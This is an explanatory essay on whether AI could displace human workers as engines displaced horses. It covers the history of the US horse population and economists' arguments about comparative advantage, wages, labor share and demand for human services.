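# Are Workers Like Horses? Economists' Objections: Comparative Advantage, Demand and Ownership

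## What happened to horses, and why economists dispute the comparison

The horse analogy is an argument that machines could do to human workers what engines did to horses. In the late 1910s, Americans kept more than 26 million horses and mules, most of them for work. By 1960, cars, trucks and tractors did the hauling and plowing, and about three million remained. "Peak horse" is the point at which the number of working horses began to fall, and the worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is that demand for human labor will also peak and then decline. Many economists reject the comparison, for reasons that include trade theory and people's ability to vote.

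### Leontief's claim

The analogy comes from Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 1973. Accounts date it variously to 1966, 1979, 1982 or 1983. The fullest statement is in his chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. Leontief argued that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. Humans would therefore lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as the role of horses in farming was "first diminished and then eliminated by the introduction of tractors." He also argued that economic theory gives no more guarantee of a job in another industry to displaced workers than it gave to displaced horses.

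The evidence for the other dates is weaker. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, drew on testimony to Congress and used horses mainly to make a point about statistics. If the harvest is divided by a shrinking number of horses, their "productivity" seems to soar just as tractors are replacing them. The 1982 date refers to an essay in *Scientific American* on the same theme. The blog Conversable Economist quotes long passages from that essay, none of which makes the comparison. It also quotes a newsletter piece of April 1983 in which Leontief remarked that "horses don't vote." Accounts that give 1966 tend not to quote anything from that year. So 1983 is the safest date for the claim. But Leontief made the standard objection to it before his critics did, writing in the 1979 article that "human beings are not horses; they can reason," and that in a democracy they can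 vote.

In the 1983 chapter, Leontief also explains why lower wages would not save workers' jobs. A farmer could put off buying a tractor by cutting the horses' oats, but only for a while, because tractors keep improving and a ration can shrink only so far. Leontief thought the limits on cutting human wages were narrow too. He did not conclude that people would disappear. He wanted shorter working hours and more income from outside the labor market, and joked that if horses could have joined a political party, Congress might have kept 20 million unemployed ones at pasture and charged it to the military budget.

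### Canals, railways and tractors

For most of the nineteenth century, better transport machinery went together with more horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), put the growth of the US herd at sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million horses and mules, in the very decades when railroads were replacing the stagecoach and the Conestoga wagon. For the twentieth century, Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives counts at five-year intervals, of which these are a selection:

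| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Compared with 1915 |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 | −19% |
| 1910 | 24.0 | −9% |
| 1915 | 26.5 | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 | −5% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −29% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −47% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −71% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | −88% |

Canals show why the early machinery did horses no harm. A horse towing a barge can move something like fifty times the load it can pull in a cart. Had the amount of freight stayed the same, the English canals of the later eighteenth century would have left 49 out of 50 horses on those routes with nothing to pull. Freight did not stay the same. Carriage became cheap, people shipped far more, and the country's demand for horses held up or grew. (Whether the canal routes themselves employed more horses than the old roads had is hard to say.)

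Railways were a tougher case, because the locomotive replaced the horse outright on long runs. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one did by 1833. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations. Each new line created short-haul work for horses at both ends, and the number of horses in British transport roughly quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In economists' terms, the locomotive was a substitute for the horse on long runs and a complement on short ones, where it made horses more valuable. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that an observer in the early 1900s could have accused people who worried about horses being replaced of a "lump of equine labor fallacy," the mistake of supposing that there is a fixed amount of horse work.

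The internal combustion engine left much less work for horses, because a truck could carry goods from door to door without needing a horse at either end. The change took longer on farms, and Olmstead and Rhode (2001) explain why in *Reshaping the Landscape*. The first gasoline tractors, in the 1900s, were huge machines modeled on the steam plow. They could plow, harrow and drive a belt, but they could not weed between the rows of a growing crop or power the equipment they towed, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. In 1915 it was reasonable to think that the tractor, like the locomotive, would leave some work for horses, and one sales booklet that year assured farmers that they would always want some horses for the light jobs.

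Tractors then took over the light jobs one by one. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor, able to work among row crops, and one of the first with a power takeoff, which drives the implement behind it. Allis-Chalmers put rubber tires on its new models in 1932, which made tractors suitable for hauling. General-purpose machines rose from 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 to 85 percent in 1940. Even so, 53 percent of farms in 1940 had horses or mules and no tractor, nearly 19 percent had both, and fewer than 5 percent had only tractors. Olmstead and Rhode judge that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for any task.

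Falling prices slowed the replacement of horses. The real price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Feed also became cheaper, in part because tractors raised farm output and pushed crop prices down. Because horses cost less to buy and keep, they could compete with better machines for a time, especially in the South. (Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took in trade to southern buyers to reduce the local supply.) Lower prices worked nationally much as Leontief said a smaller oats ration would, by delaying the horses' replacement.

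### Fewer jobs for horses, and fewer horses

Leontief's claim was about demand for horse labor, but the figure people usually quote is the number of horses. This difference matters when the comparison turns to people.

Owners decided whether horses bred, and they based that decision on prices. Olmstead and Rhode compare the market price of a mature horse with the cost of raising a colt, a ratio they are tempted to call "Dobbin's q" after a standard measure of when investment pays. A lasting 10 percent drop in this ratio cut the number of colts relative to the herd by roughly 7 to 9 percent. The number of registered studs in six important breeding states peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds a decade later. By 1931 the US Department of Agriculture was warning that breeders produced only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the herd. With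 too few colts to replace older animals, the average age of draft animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12 and a half in 1935.

Slaughter played a small part in the decline of farm horses until its later years. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the same department, compares the number of animals leaving farms each year with the number killed in federally inspected plants. In 1940 some 314,000 horses and mules left farms and the plants slaughtered about 19,000, or 6 percent. The share reached 36 percent in 1948 and 49 percent in 1956, mostly for dog and cat food. These figures exclude plants without federal inspection, so the true shares may be higher. Olmstead and Rhode think affection was one reason slaughter was limited early on, since many farmers kept their old animals after buying a machine.

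Farms ran out of work for horses and mules well before they got rid of the animals. Csorba reports that in 1956 about two-thirds of the farms still using horses or mules worked them on fewer than ten days in the year. The number of horses later rose again, although the work did not return. Kilby cites an industry count of 9.2 million horses in 2003, when people kept them mainly for recreation and company.

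Human numbers are different because no employer decides how many children workers have. If demand for human labor collapsed, the people would still be there, and the damage would appear in wages, hours and who receives the country's income. The price of a horse is therefore a better guide than the number of horses, since it reflects what buyers expect the animal's work to be worth beyond its upkeep. The price had already halved by 1925, when the number of horses was only a sixth below its 1915 level.

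### Jones's "Horses" and the speed of the fall

Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, revived the analogy in December 2025 with a very short talk, *Horses*. Jones focuses on how engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. Steam engines date from about 1700 and improved by some 20 percent a decade for two centuries, or nearly fortyfold in total. For the first 120 years this had no effect on horses. Then, Jones says, "between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the US disappeared."

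The 90 percent figure is wrong for those dates. Kilby's counts fall from 18.9 million in 1930 to 7.6 million in 1950, a drop of 60 percent. The drop of nearly 90 percent took 45 years, from 1915 to 1960. The decline was also fairly steady, more a slope than a cliff, with the herd losing between 4.5 and 6.3 million animals in every decade from 1920 to 1960.

Horse numbers did collapse as far and as fast as Jones describes, but earlier and off the farm. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates of 3.45 million horses off the farm in 1910 and 380,000 in 1925, a drop of 89 percent in fifteen years. City horses mostly hauled things, which trucks could also do. Farmers, too, quickly shifted their investment away from horses. By the mid-1920s animals usually accounted for only 15 to 30 percent of farmers' new investment in horsepower, though they still supplied most of the power in use. So a weaker version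 of Jones's point holds up. Horses became a bad investment within about a decade, then took a generation or more to disappear, because they live a long time and early tractors could do only some of their jobs.

### The economists' terms and their objections

Some of the distrust of Leontief comes from his forecasting record. He wrote when US unemployment was above 10 percent, and he saw it rising from one business cycle to the next. Conversable Economist points out that this trend did not continue, and that unemployment was at 5.5 percent or below during several later periods. The failed forecast is only weak evidence against the analogy, because horses were also doing well until about 1915. An objection to the analogy has to rest on some difference between people and horses, and economists' objections depend on a few terms.

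The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, and in a competitive market it sets the wage. If a fourth baker adds $150 a day to a bakery's bread sales, after the cost of flour, the owner will pay that baker up to $150 a day. *Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative given up. If someone turns down a $90 shift to paint the kitchen, the painting costs them $90 plus the price of the paint.

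A producer has an *absolute advantage* in something if it can make more of it than another producer can with the same time or resources. Suppose Ana can cook dinner in 30 minutes and clean the flat in 60, while Ben needs 60 minutes to cook and 80 to clean. Ana has the absolute advantage in both. *Comparative advantage* means being able to do something at a lower opportunity cost. Ben has a comparative advantage in cleaning, because the household forgoes one and a third dinners when he cleans and two when Ana does.

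A *subsistence wage* just covers what a worker needs to stay alive. If food and a room cost $40 a day, nobody can live for long on a job that pays $30. The equivalent for a horse is the cost of its keep, which in the early twentieth century included each year's crop from about three acres. An owner who cares only about money keeps a working horse as long as its marginal product covers that cost. The *labor share* is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital and land. A café that has $1,000 left after paying its suppliers, and pays $600 of it in wages, has a labor share of 60 percent. The share can fall while wages rise if total income grows fast enough.

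Economists dispute the comparison for several reasons. The economics writer Noah Smith, among others, argues that people will keep a comparative advantage in something however capable machines become, so it can still pay to hire them. People can learn kinds of work that do not exist yet far more readily than horses can. They are also customers, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee stress that they want some of what they buy to come from other people. They can own the machines and live on the income, and they can vote for a different outcome or revolt if voting fails.

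## Comparative advantage, and whether it guarantees a living wage

The objection from comparative advantage does not depend on people being better than machines at anything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of which could look much like today's.

### The doctor and the engineer

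Smith's 2026 repost of the article illustrates the argument with invented prices. In an hour, one unit of compute can produce $1,000 as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour, and would produce much less doing anything else. If the AI sees the patient, society gains $1,000 of medicine but loses $2,000 of engineering. If the human does, the engineering still gets done and the total is $2,200. So it pays to hire the human, even though the AI is five times as productive at the job.

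This works only because compute is limited. Smith's other example is a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because his time is limited and worth more spent on deals. The stronger producer must face a limit that the weaker one does not. Smith thinks compute could be that limit for AI, because human brains and muscles don't use it.

An obvious reply is that an AI, unlike the venture capitalist, can be copied by anyone with the hardware. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) points out that AI workers are software, so their numbers can grow at least as fast as manufacturers build new machines to run them. Smith, who has heard versions of this objection many times, answers that comparative advantage still matters no matter how much compute there is. He argues that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from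 AI, so the value of AI's best use keeps rising.

That answer is half right. Suppose companies build so much compute that the $2,000 engineering jobs run out, and the best use left for the next unit is a $600 job. An AI appointment worth $1,000 now costs $600. The human doctor's hour does a fifth as much for the patient, so she can charge at most a fifth of $600, or $120. Smith is right that her fee never reaches zero as long as compute has other uses. But comparative advantage holds whether her fee falls, as it does here, or rises, as it would if valuable jobs for AI multiplied faster than compute.

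Smith said that good jobs were possible, not guaranteed, if something limits AI but not people. In the 2026 introduction, he complains that readers took him to be promising good jobs forever.

### Why the horse's advantage did not save it

Horses had a comparative advantage too, as Smith admits. Some made-up round numbers show how little it can be worth:

| | Horse | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Acres plowed in a day | 1 | 5 |
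| Or ton-miles hauled in a day | 5 | 50 |
| Hauling given up to plow one acre | 5 ton-miles | 10 ton-miles |

The horse gives up less hauling for each acre it plows than the tractor does, so its comparative advantage is in plowing. A farmer with one of each should plow with the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles a day. The tractor can haul that much in a fifth of a day, so if a tractor costs $10 a day to hire, the horse's day is worth at most $2. If the hire price falls to $5, the horse's day is worth at most $1.

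If the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer keeps it when tractors cost $10 but gets rid of it when they cost $5. The horse has a comparative advantage in plowing at both prices, and it plows just as well as before.

Feed got cheaper as tractors spread, which helped horses for a while, but not enough, because feed was only part of the cost of keeping a horse. The rest went on shelter, land and the farmer's time. If feed makes up half of the $1.50, halving its price lowers the total to about $1.13, still more than the $1 the horse earns. Smith mostly blames the costs other than feed. He argues that urban land for stables and the human effort of looking after horses became scarce, and that owners found more profitable uses for both.

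AI might lower people's living costs more broadly than tractors lowered those of horses, because it could make building and medicine cheaper as well as food. It would be less likely to make land and energy cheaper if it needed large amounts of them itself.

### Smith's case for limiting data centers

Smith worries most about energy. His argument requires AI to be limited by something people don't need, but people need energy too. If builders can always turn more energy into more compute, AI's owners may bid up the price of energy until ordinary people cannot afford fuel or even food. He gives milder precedents, such as farms that take most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave nearby households short.

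In 2024 Smith hoped that the difficulty of making chips would limit the supply of compute, separately from any limit on energy. He cited Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not risen that fast, so he reasoned that compute must also be constrained by something people don't need to live. This is weak evidence for a lasting limit. Rock's law implies that the cost of a factory rose about a hundredfold between 1980 and 2007, yet the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold over the same period, according to figures in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025).

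Smith now puts more weight on law. He wants some restriction on the land and energy that data centers use, though not necessarily the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders proposes. Smith (2026), in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, reports that they already consume more than 7 percent of US electricity. He offers two remedies: share out the income from AI so that people can afford the resources they need, or reserve enough of those resources for human use. He is against stopping construction now, because he thinks it is the main thing keeping the US economy growing. (New York imposed a moratorium in July 2026 and Texas followed in August.)

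A legal cap would hold down the price of energy for households and give AI a limit that people do not share, which is the condition Smith started from. But comparative advantage would then support a decent wage only because a legislature passed the cap.

### Barnett's reply: land does not grow

Barnett, who wrote his article for the research group Epoch AI, argues that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage at all, including one too low to buy enough food. The principle tells two parties that both gain by specializing and trading. It puts no lower limit on the size of the gain. His own forecast starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

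Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

Here Y is output, L is labor, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. The wage is the marginal product of labor, a A Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ Wᶜ. If AGI can do any job a person can, every AI worker adds to L just as a person would.

To see what this implies, take a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. Multiply labor and capital by 1,000, and leave land and technology alone. The extra labor multiplies the wage by 1,000 to the power −0.4, and the extra capital multiplies it by 1,000 to the power 0.3. Together that makes 1,000 to the power −0.1, or about one half. If all the original workers were human and all the new ones are AI, the country's income changes roughly like this:

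| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages of human workers | 60 | 30 |
| Earnings of AI workers | 0 | 30,000 |
| Income from capital | 30 | 15,000 |
| Rent from land | 10 | 5,000 |
| Total output | 100 | 50,000 |

Output grows 500-fold, but human wages halve, and technology would have to become twice as productive to keep them where they were. If AI workers multiply by 1,000 and capital does not grow, the wage falls by 94 percent. Barnett considers a milder form of this plausible in the near term, because the world's supply of compute doubles every few years and nobody could double the US railroad network that quickly.

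Technology may well improve fast enough to prevent this for a long time, as it did after the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett expects AI to speed up that improvement. But he doubts that technology can keep improving fast enough forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, each addition to the AI workforce pushes wages down a little further. In an economy with only human workers, wages stop falling at subsistence, because workers starve and labor becomes scarcer. With AI workers, wages can keep falling until they just cover the energy an AI needs to do the same work.

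The equation shows that wages could fall below subsistence, but it doesn't reliably predict when. With land's exponent at 0.1, cutting wages to a tenth of their level would take ten billion times as much labor and capital. Wages would fall much sooner if production relied on a resource that was harder to do without. Barnett therefore describes his odds as guesses informed by the model. He puts the chance that human wages drop below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He is still broadly optimistic about people's welfare, since they could have income from investments, governments or charity.

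### Restrepo's reply: wages settle, and income outgrows them

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, gets a less bleak result by assuming that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In his model, AGI can replace a unit of any kind of human work with a finite amount of compute, though that amount may be very large for some kinds. The supply of compute then grows without limit.

Restrepo separates work that growth requires, such as producing energy, from work that can stay constant while the economy expands, which might include crafts or hospitality. He shows that AI ends up doing at least part of every essential kind of work. This fits the theory of comparative advantage developed by the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, even though the theory seems to imply that AI and people would specialize. In Ricardo's theory, a large enough trading partner makes both goods and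 sets their relative price. Restrepo's slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, illustrate this with bread and wine. If AI makes only bread and people make only wine, the supply of bread grows with compute while the supply of wine does not. Soon another bottle is worth so much more than another loaf that some compute should move into wine.

From then on, a worker's wage equals the value of the compute needed to replace them. If it takes 10 units of compute to replace an hour of nursing, and each unit adds $4 to output wherever it is used, the nurse earns $40 an hour. The horse's daily wage was set the same way, at one-fifth of the price of a tractor's day, and the horse lost out because that price kept falling. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute eventually stops falling while still above zero, because nothing else is scarce enough to limit output. Twice as much compute can then produce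 almost twice as much of everything.

Wages therefore also settle at a fixed level, while output keeps growing. Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replace all human workers. If the economy has 100 units of compute, labor receives half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, output is 50 times larger, but wages are the same and labor receives only 1 percent of income. As compute grows further, labor's share tends to zero. Restrepo cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴ operations per second for the world's computers, compared with 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* finds that labor's share of income also tends to zero in every canonical model of automation and growth, provided that automation goes far enough.

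Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, shows that if some essential physical work is impossible to automate, labor can keep a fixed share of income however much compute there is. If automating that work is possible but takes a great deal of compute, the protection lasts only until there is enough compute to do it. In Bara's example, which uses very rough numbers, labor still receives half of income after machines take over the cognitive work, and loses that half about 80 years later.

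Restrepo's model supports Smith's main point that people would still have work in a world where AI can do everything, and would earn a positive wage because compute has other uses. It does not support Smith's hope that pay will rise along with everything else. Smith imagines a society with an income of $10 million per person, where customers readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor. In Restrepo's model, the customer's wealth makes little difference, because nobody pays a barber more than the compute for an equally good haircut would cost. The same limit applies to jobs that AI leaves alone, since they would be worth automating if they paid more.

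### Could workers do without AI?

Restrepo also argues that wages have a floor, which is the closest thing in this debate to a guarantee. Suppose 1,000 workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce produced $100 million a year before AGI, and the AGI economy pays them only $80 million. Someone could hire them at that wage, have them work in the old way in a zone without AI, and make $20 million. In a competitive economy, competition for that gain would push their wages up to at least $100 million. This holds even if no one ever sets up such a zone, as long as someone could. It follows that total wages never fall below their level before AGI.

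The proof depends on compute and skill being the only scarce resources, as Restrepo acknowledges. Real workers would also need fields, buildings and power in their zone, and they would have to match the prices the AGI economy pays for them. In the example with fixed land, rents rose 500-fold. Restrepo replies that AGI should help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and rents combined would still rise. The table above supports the second point, since wages plus rent rise from 70 to about 5,000. But wages alone halve, so the gain goes mainly to people who own land.

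In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured." They note that materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth even with AGI. They also question the proof's starting point, an economy with no automation by compute. Because today's economy is already partly automated, the proof does not show whether workers would gain or lose relative to their current position.

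Tools and machines raise the same difficulty as land. The essay *wages under superintelligence* argues that if AI gets more out of every machine than people do, it will outbid them for machines, and people will be left with what they can earn with their bare hands. One reader objected that the Amish live much better than that without joining the modern economy. That is true, but the Amish already have farms and tools, so they are weak evidence about people who would have to buy theirs in competition with AI.

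The guarantee is also weak because it covers total wages, not each person's. If ten translators earn $60,000 each and ten nurses earn $40,000 each, their wages total $1 million. Suppose that after AGI the translators earn $20,000 each and the nurses $90,000, for a total of $1.1 million. Total wages have risen, but every translator has lost two-thirds of their pay. The translators can't recreate the old economy in a separate zone, because it needed nurses, and the nurses are now better off outside.

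Restrepo expects sudden losses of this kind if compute is plentiful and automation is limited by AI's abilities, because firms then automate each task as soon as AI can do it. If automation is limited by a shortage of compute, wages adjust gradually. While a group of workers can still do an essential task that AI cannot, they earn a premium for being scarce. When AI learns to do it, the premium disappears and their pay drops to the cost of the compute that could replace them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find something similar for labor as a whole. In their model, wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. Smith, who recommends the model to his readers, thinks the collapse would be large but partial. In his view, people lose the premium for skills that machines lacked but still earn a wage set by comparative advantage.

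Restrepo's zone also suggests a difference between people and horses, though this is an inference from the argument and not part of it. The roughly three acres that fed a working horse could still feed it after the tractor arrived, but horses didn't own the land, and its owners had better uses for it. People can own land, and those with enough to live on have a fallback that horses lacked. Workers who own none would have to rent it at whatever price the owners of AI were willing to pay, which would put them in much the same position as horses.

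## Demand for human work: new tasks, personal services and spending

Wages depend on what customers want to buy as well as on what workers can produce. But even unlimited wants would not guarantee work for people, because machines could do all the producing. The claim that they would is the weakest argument from demand. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reject it and trace it to the economist Alfred Marshall, who wrote in 1890 that human wants are "countless in number." Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century but did almost nothing for horses, because engines supplied the extra transport.

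### Wants that only people can meet

Brynjolfsson and McAfee make a better argument, that people sometimes want a service to come from a person. Audiences go to a play or a match to see what other people can do, and regulars choose a bar partly for the company, so the same drink poured by a robot would not be a full substitute. They call this the strongest reason to expect that human labor will not disappear soon, but admit there may not be enough of this demand in the long run.

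Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls this part of the economy the relational sector in *What will be scarce?* He thinks it could extend well beyond performers. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave the example of a doctor. If patients will pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person who can comfort them, the doctor still has work even if AI takes over the rest of the job. By contrast, he said, a horse was only an input, and customers cared about the output.

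That was true of cart horses but not of all horses. People at a racetrack or a riding school want the horse itself, and engines never replaced horses there. But these uses support far fewer horses, and even the 9.2 million horses of 2003 were only about a third of the 1915 total. Nobody can shrink the workforce to fit the jobs, as breeders did with the herd, so personal services would have to expand enough to employ most of the people who now do something else.

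Imas has some evidence that the preference is real. In one experiment, people bidding their own money for an art print offered much more if a person had made it. When the researchers said there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell sharply, while bids for the AI print did not change. Brian Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026) reports a less stark contrast, with exclusivity adding 44 percent to the value of human-made art and 21 percent to that of AI-made art. But art is a favorable case, since who made it is a large part of what the buyer pays for. Nobody knows how much extra people would pay for a human accountant, and Imas complains that the data do not exist.

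Philip Trammell, the economist who wrote Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, expects the share of spending that goes to human work to shrink. On the same podcast, he imagined a Mongolian in the distant past trying to predict the effects of automation. The forecaster might have seen that machines would make transport and yogurt cheap, and concluded that people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people kept inventing other things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible.

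Albrecht answers with the history of spending. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75 percent of the long shift from farming to manufacturing to services to rising incomes, and the rest to changing prices. Richer people have consistently wanted more services. However, until recently almost every service came with a person attached, so this history cannot show whether customers wanted the person or just the service. (Restrepo's cap on wages would apply here too, because he assumes that enough compute can reproduce even the human touch.)

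### New tasks and versatility

Workers who lose their jobs to machines can also move into new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, model an economy in which automation takes tasks away from workers while innovation creates new ones that people do better. In an earlier summary, *The race between machines and humans*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) answered Leontief by arguing that people have a comparative advantage in new and complex tasks and that horses did not. Railroads put stagecoach drivers out of work but created jobs for engineers, conductors and repairers.

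New work has also been important more recently. In 2000, about 70 percent of US software developers held new job titles. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about half of the 17.5 percent growth in US employment between 1980 and 2007 to the extra growth of occupations with new titles.

They also explain why the two forces might stay in balance. When automation pushes wages down, inventing new uses for labor becomes more profitable than automating further. But this correction fails if automation becomes permanently easier to invent than new tasks, which AI could bring about. The 2018 model is one of those in which, as Forethought notes, enough automation pushes labor's share of income toward zero.

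But AI may learn the new tasks as quickly as people do. Suppose innovators create enough new tasks each year to employ a million people, and machines take 40 years to learn each one. At any time, 40 million people have work that machines cannot yet do. If AI needs only four years to learn each task, the number falls to 4 million, unless new tasks appear ten times as fast. If AI can do each task from the day someone invents it, the number falls to zero.

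John Horton, in *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, puts more weight on versatility. He thinks horses did badly because all they could do was push and pull. A laid-off truck driver could work in construction, maintenance or customer service for roughly similar pay. An accountant would find fewer openings at the old salary, so Horton thinks accountants are more like horses than truck drivers are. This is a good argument about machines that take over one occupation at a time, but if AI took over driving, customer service and bookkeeping within a few years of each other, the drivers would have fewer jobs to move to and more competition for them.

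The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2025 that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, but that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. Perfect substitutes replace each other at the same ratio in every task. If AI were a perfect substitute for people, an AI that could do the work of ten programmers could also do the work of exactly ten piano teachers. Tabarrok expects the ratio to vary widely between tasks, so people can specialize where AI's lead is smallest, and he expects them to produce more when there is more AI to work alongside. He concedes that their pay could still fall if AI makes what they produce so abundant that prices drop faster than their output rises.

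The history of the tractor does not fit this argument well. Early tractors could not weed a growing crop, so they were far from perfect substitutes for horses, but later models took over that job too. A machine can also take over every task without being a perfect substitute. *Strong AI*, on the blog Continuations, points out that a tractor is not a horse. Employment depends on whether the machine does the job at a lower cost.

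Suppose AI can draft a contract for $1 that a lawyer would draft for $1,000, and give a piano lesson for $20 that a teacher would give for $30. The cost ratios, 1,000 and 1.5, are so different that AI and human workers are far from perfect substitutes. A customer who cares only about price and quality still chooses the AI both times, unless the teacher will work for less than $20.

Tabarrok also points out that people can use new machines, whereas a horse could not drive a tractor. This difference is why farmers can earn a good living even though food has become cheap. The advantage lasts only as long as the machines need people to operate them.

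### Could demand fall to zero?

According to Albrecht, demand for human labor would disappear entirely only if people bought nothing that involved human work at any point in its supply chain. A cup of coffee, for example, involves the work of the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and whoever built the truck. When AI makes something cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else, and that purchase would also have to involve no human work.

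Nothing in today's economy is close to this. Trammell told Patel that if you trace US computers and electronics back through their supply chains, capital receives only about half of the value. Albrecht finds that the industries that buy the most software pay 67 percent of their value added to workers, compared with 55 percent in those that buy the least. But Trammell does expect machines to take over some supply chains completely.

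To show how hard it is for labor's share of spending to reach zero, Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy and that human work makes up at least 30 percent of the value of the rest. Labor then receives at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent, of all spending. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on both assumptions.

The horse analogy could also hold without demand for human work falling to zero. Demand for horse work never reached zero, but a few days of work did not pay for a horse's keep for a year.

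Josh Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, shows how demand for human work can survive while pay falls. His rule is that a person gets a task if the wage divided by the person's output is less than the price of compute divided by the AI's output. Suppose a nurse earns $30 an hour and changes six dressings in that time, at $5 each, while a robot uses $10 of compute per dressing. The clinic hires the nurse. If the robot becomes four times as efficient, its cost falls to $2.50 per dressing, and the nurse keeps the work only by accepting less than $15 an hour.

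Hendrickson expects the price of compute to rise as AI improves, because more firms will want it. If the price doubled, the robot's cost would go back up to $5 and the nurse could again charge almost $30. He also expects cheaper labor and a bigger economy to encourage new kinds of work for people. But he accepts that comparative advantage is "hardly something to hang one's hat on" if everyone ends up at subsistence.

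Much then depends on whether AI complements human work or replaces it. Cheaper AI-written treatment plans would mean more work for nurses if each plan needed ten minutes of a nurse's time, but not if a robot could do that work too.

### How much spending would have to go to people?

How far labor's share can fall before pay does depends on how much output grows. Suppose output is 100 and 60 percent of spending pays for human work, counting the whole supply chain, so workers earn 60. Then output grows tenfold, to 1,000, with the same number of workers:

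| Share of spending that pays for human work | Workers' total income | Change from 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | +67% |
| 6% | 60 | None |
| 4.5% (Albrecht's bound) | 45 | −25% |
| 3% | 30 | −50% |

The break-even share is the share of spending at which workers earn as much as before, and it equals their old share divided by the factor by which output grows. If output grew a hundredfold, the break-even share would fall from 60 percent to 0.6 percent. Workers who received that share could still be worse off if land or energy, which they need to live, became more expensive relative to everything else.

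In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), David Autor and B.N. Kausik prove more generally that a competitive economy has a labor share at which wages are highest, and that this share depends only on capital per worker. While labor's share is above that level, further automation raises wages even as it lowers the share. Automation that pushes the share well below that level can lower wages too.

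The table takes customers' spending as given, but consumers need income before they can spend. Patel raised this problem with Imas and Trammell. A barista spends some of her pay on haircuts and concerts, and the rest on goods that machines make. The money she spends on those goods goes to the machines' owners, and workers earn it back only if the owners spend it on human work.

Owners may prefer to build more machines. In the earlier example of an economy with an output of 1,000, if everyone spends 10 percent of their consumption on human work, workers earn 100 when all income is consumed. If the owners of AI instead put half of their income into machines that other machines build, workers earn about 53, which is less than the 60 they started with. Workers' earnings therefore depend on who the owners are and what they want, as well as on how much the economy produces.

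### Garicano's three conditions

Luis Garicano's *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025) sets out when AI would displace people as engines displaced horses. In his model, work consists of solving problems, and someone first has to turn a messy need into a problem that AI can attempt by specifying the job, supplying the data and arranging to check the result. People are at risk only if AI can work without them, there is more compute than worthwhile problems can use, and defining new problems costs too much.

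To see why the cost of defining a problem matters, suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80 percent of the problems it attempts, so an attempt is worth $80. If defining a problem costs $50, entrepreneurs keep adding problems until all the compute is in use, and they pay the remaining $30 for the compute in each attempt. It is then worth paying people whose work saves compute. If defining a problem costs $90, nobody adds any. Once there is more compute than the existing problems require, its price falls to zero, and everyone less able than the AI to solve problems is out of work.

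If AI still needs a person for every problem, plentiful compute instead makes human time the bottleneck, and all the income goes to labor. Experts lose part of their premium, though, because deep knowledge adds less when everyone has a capable AI.

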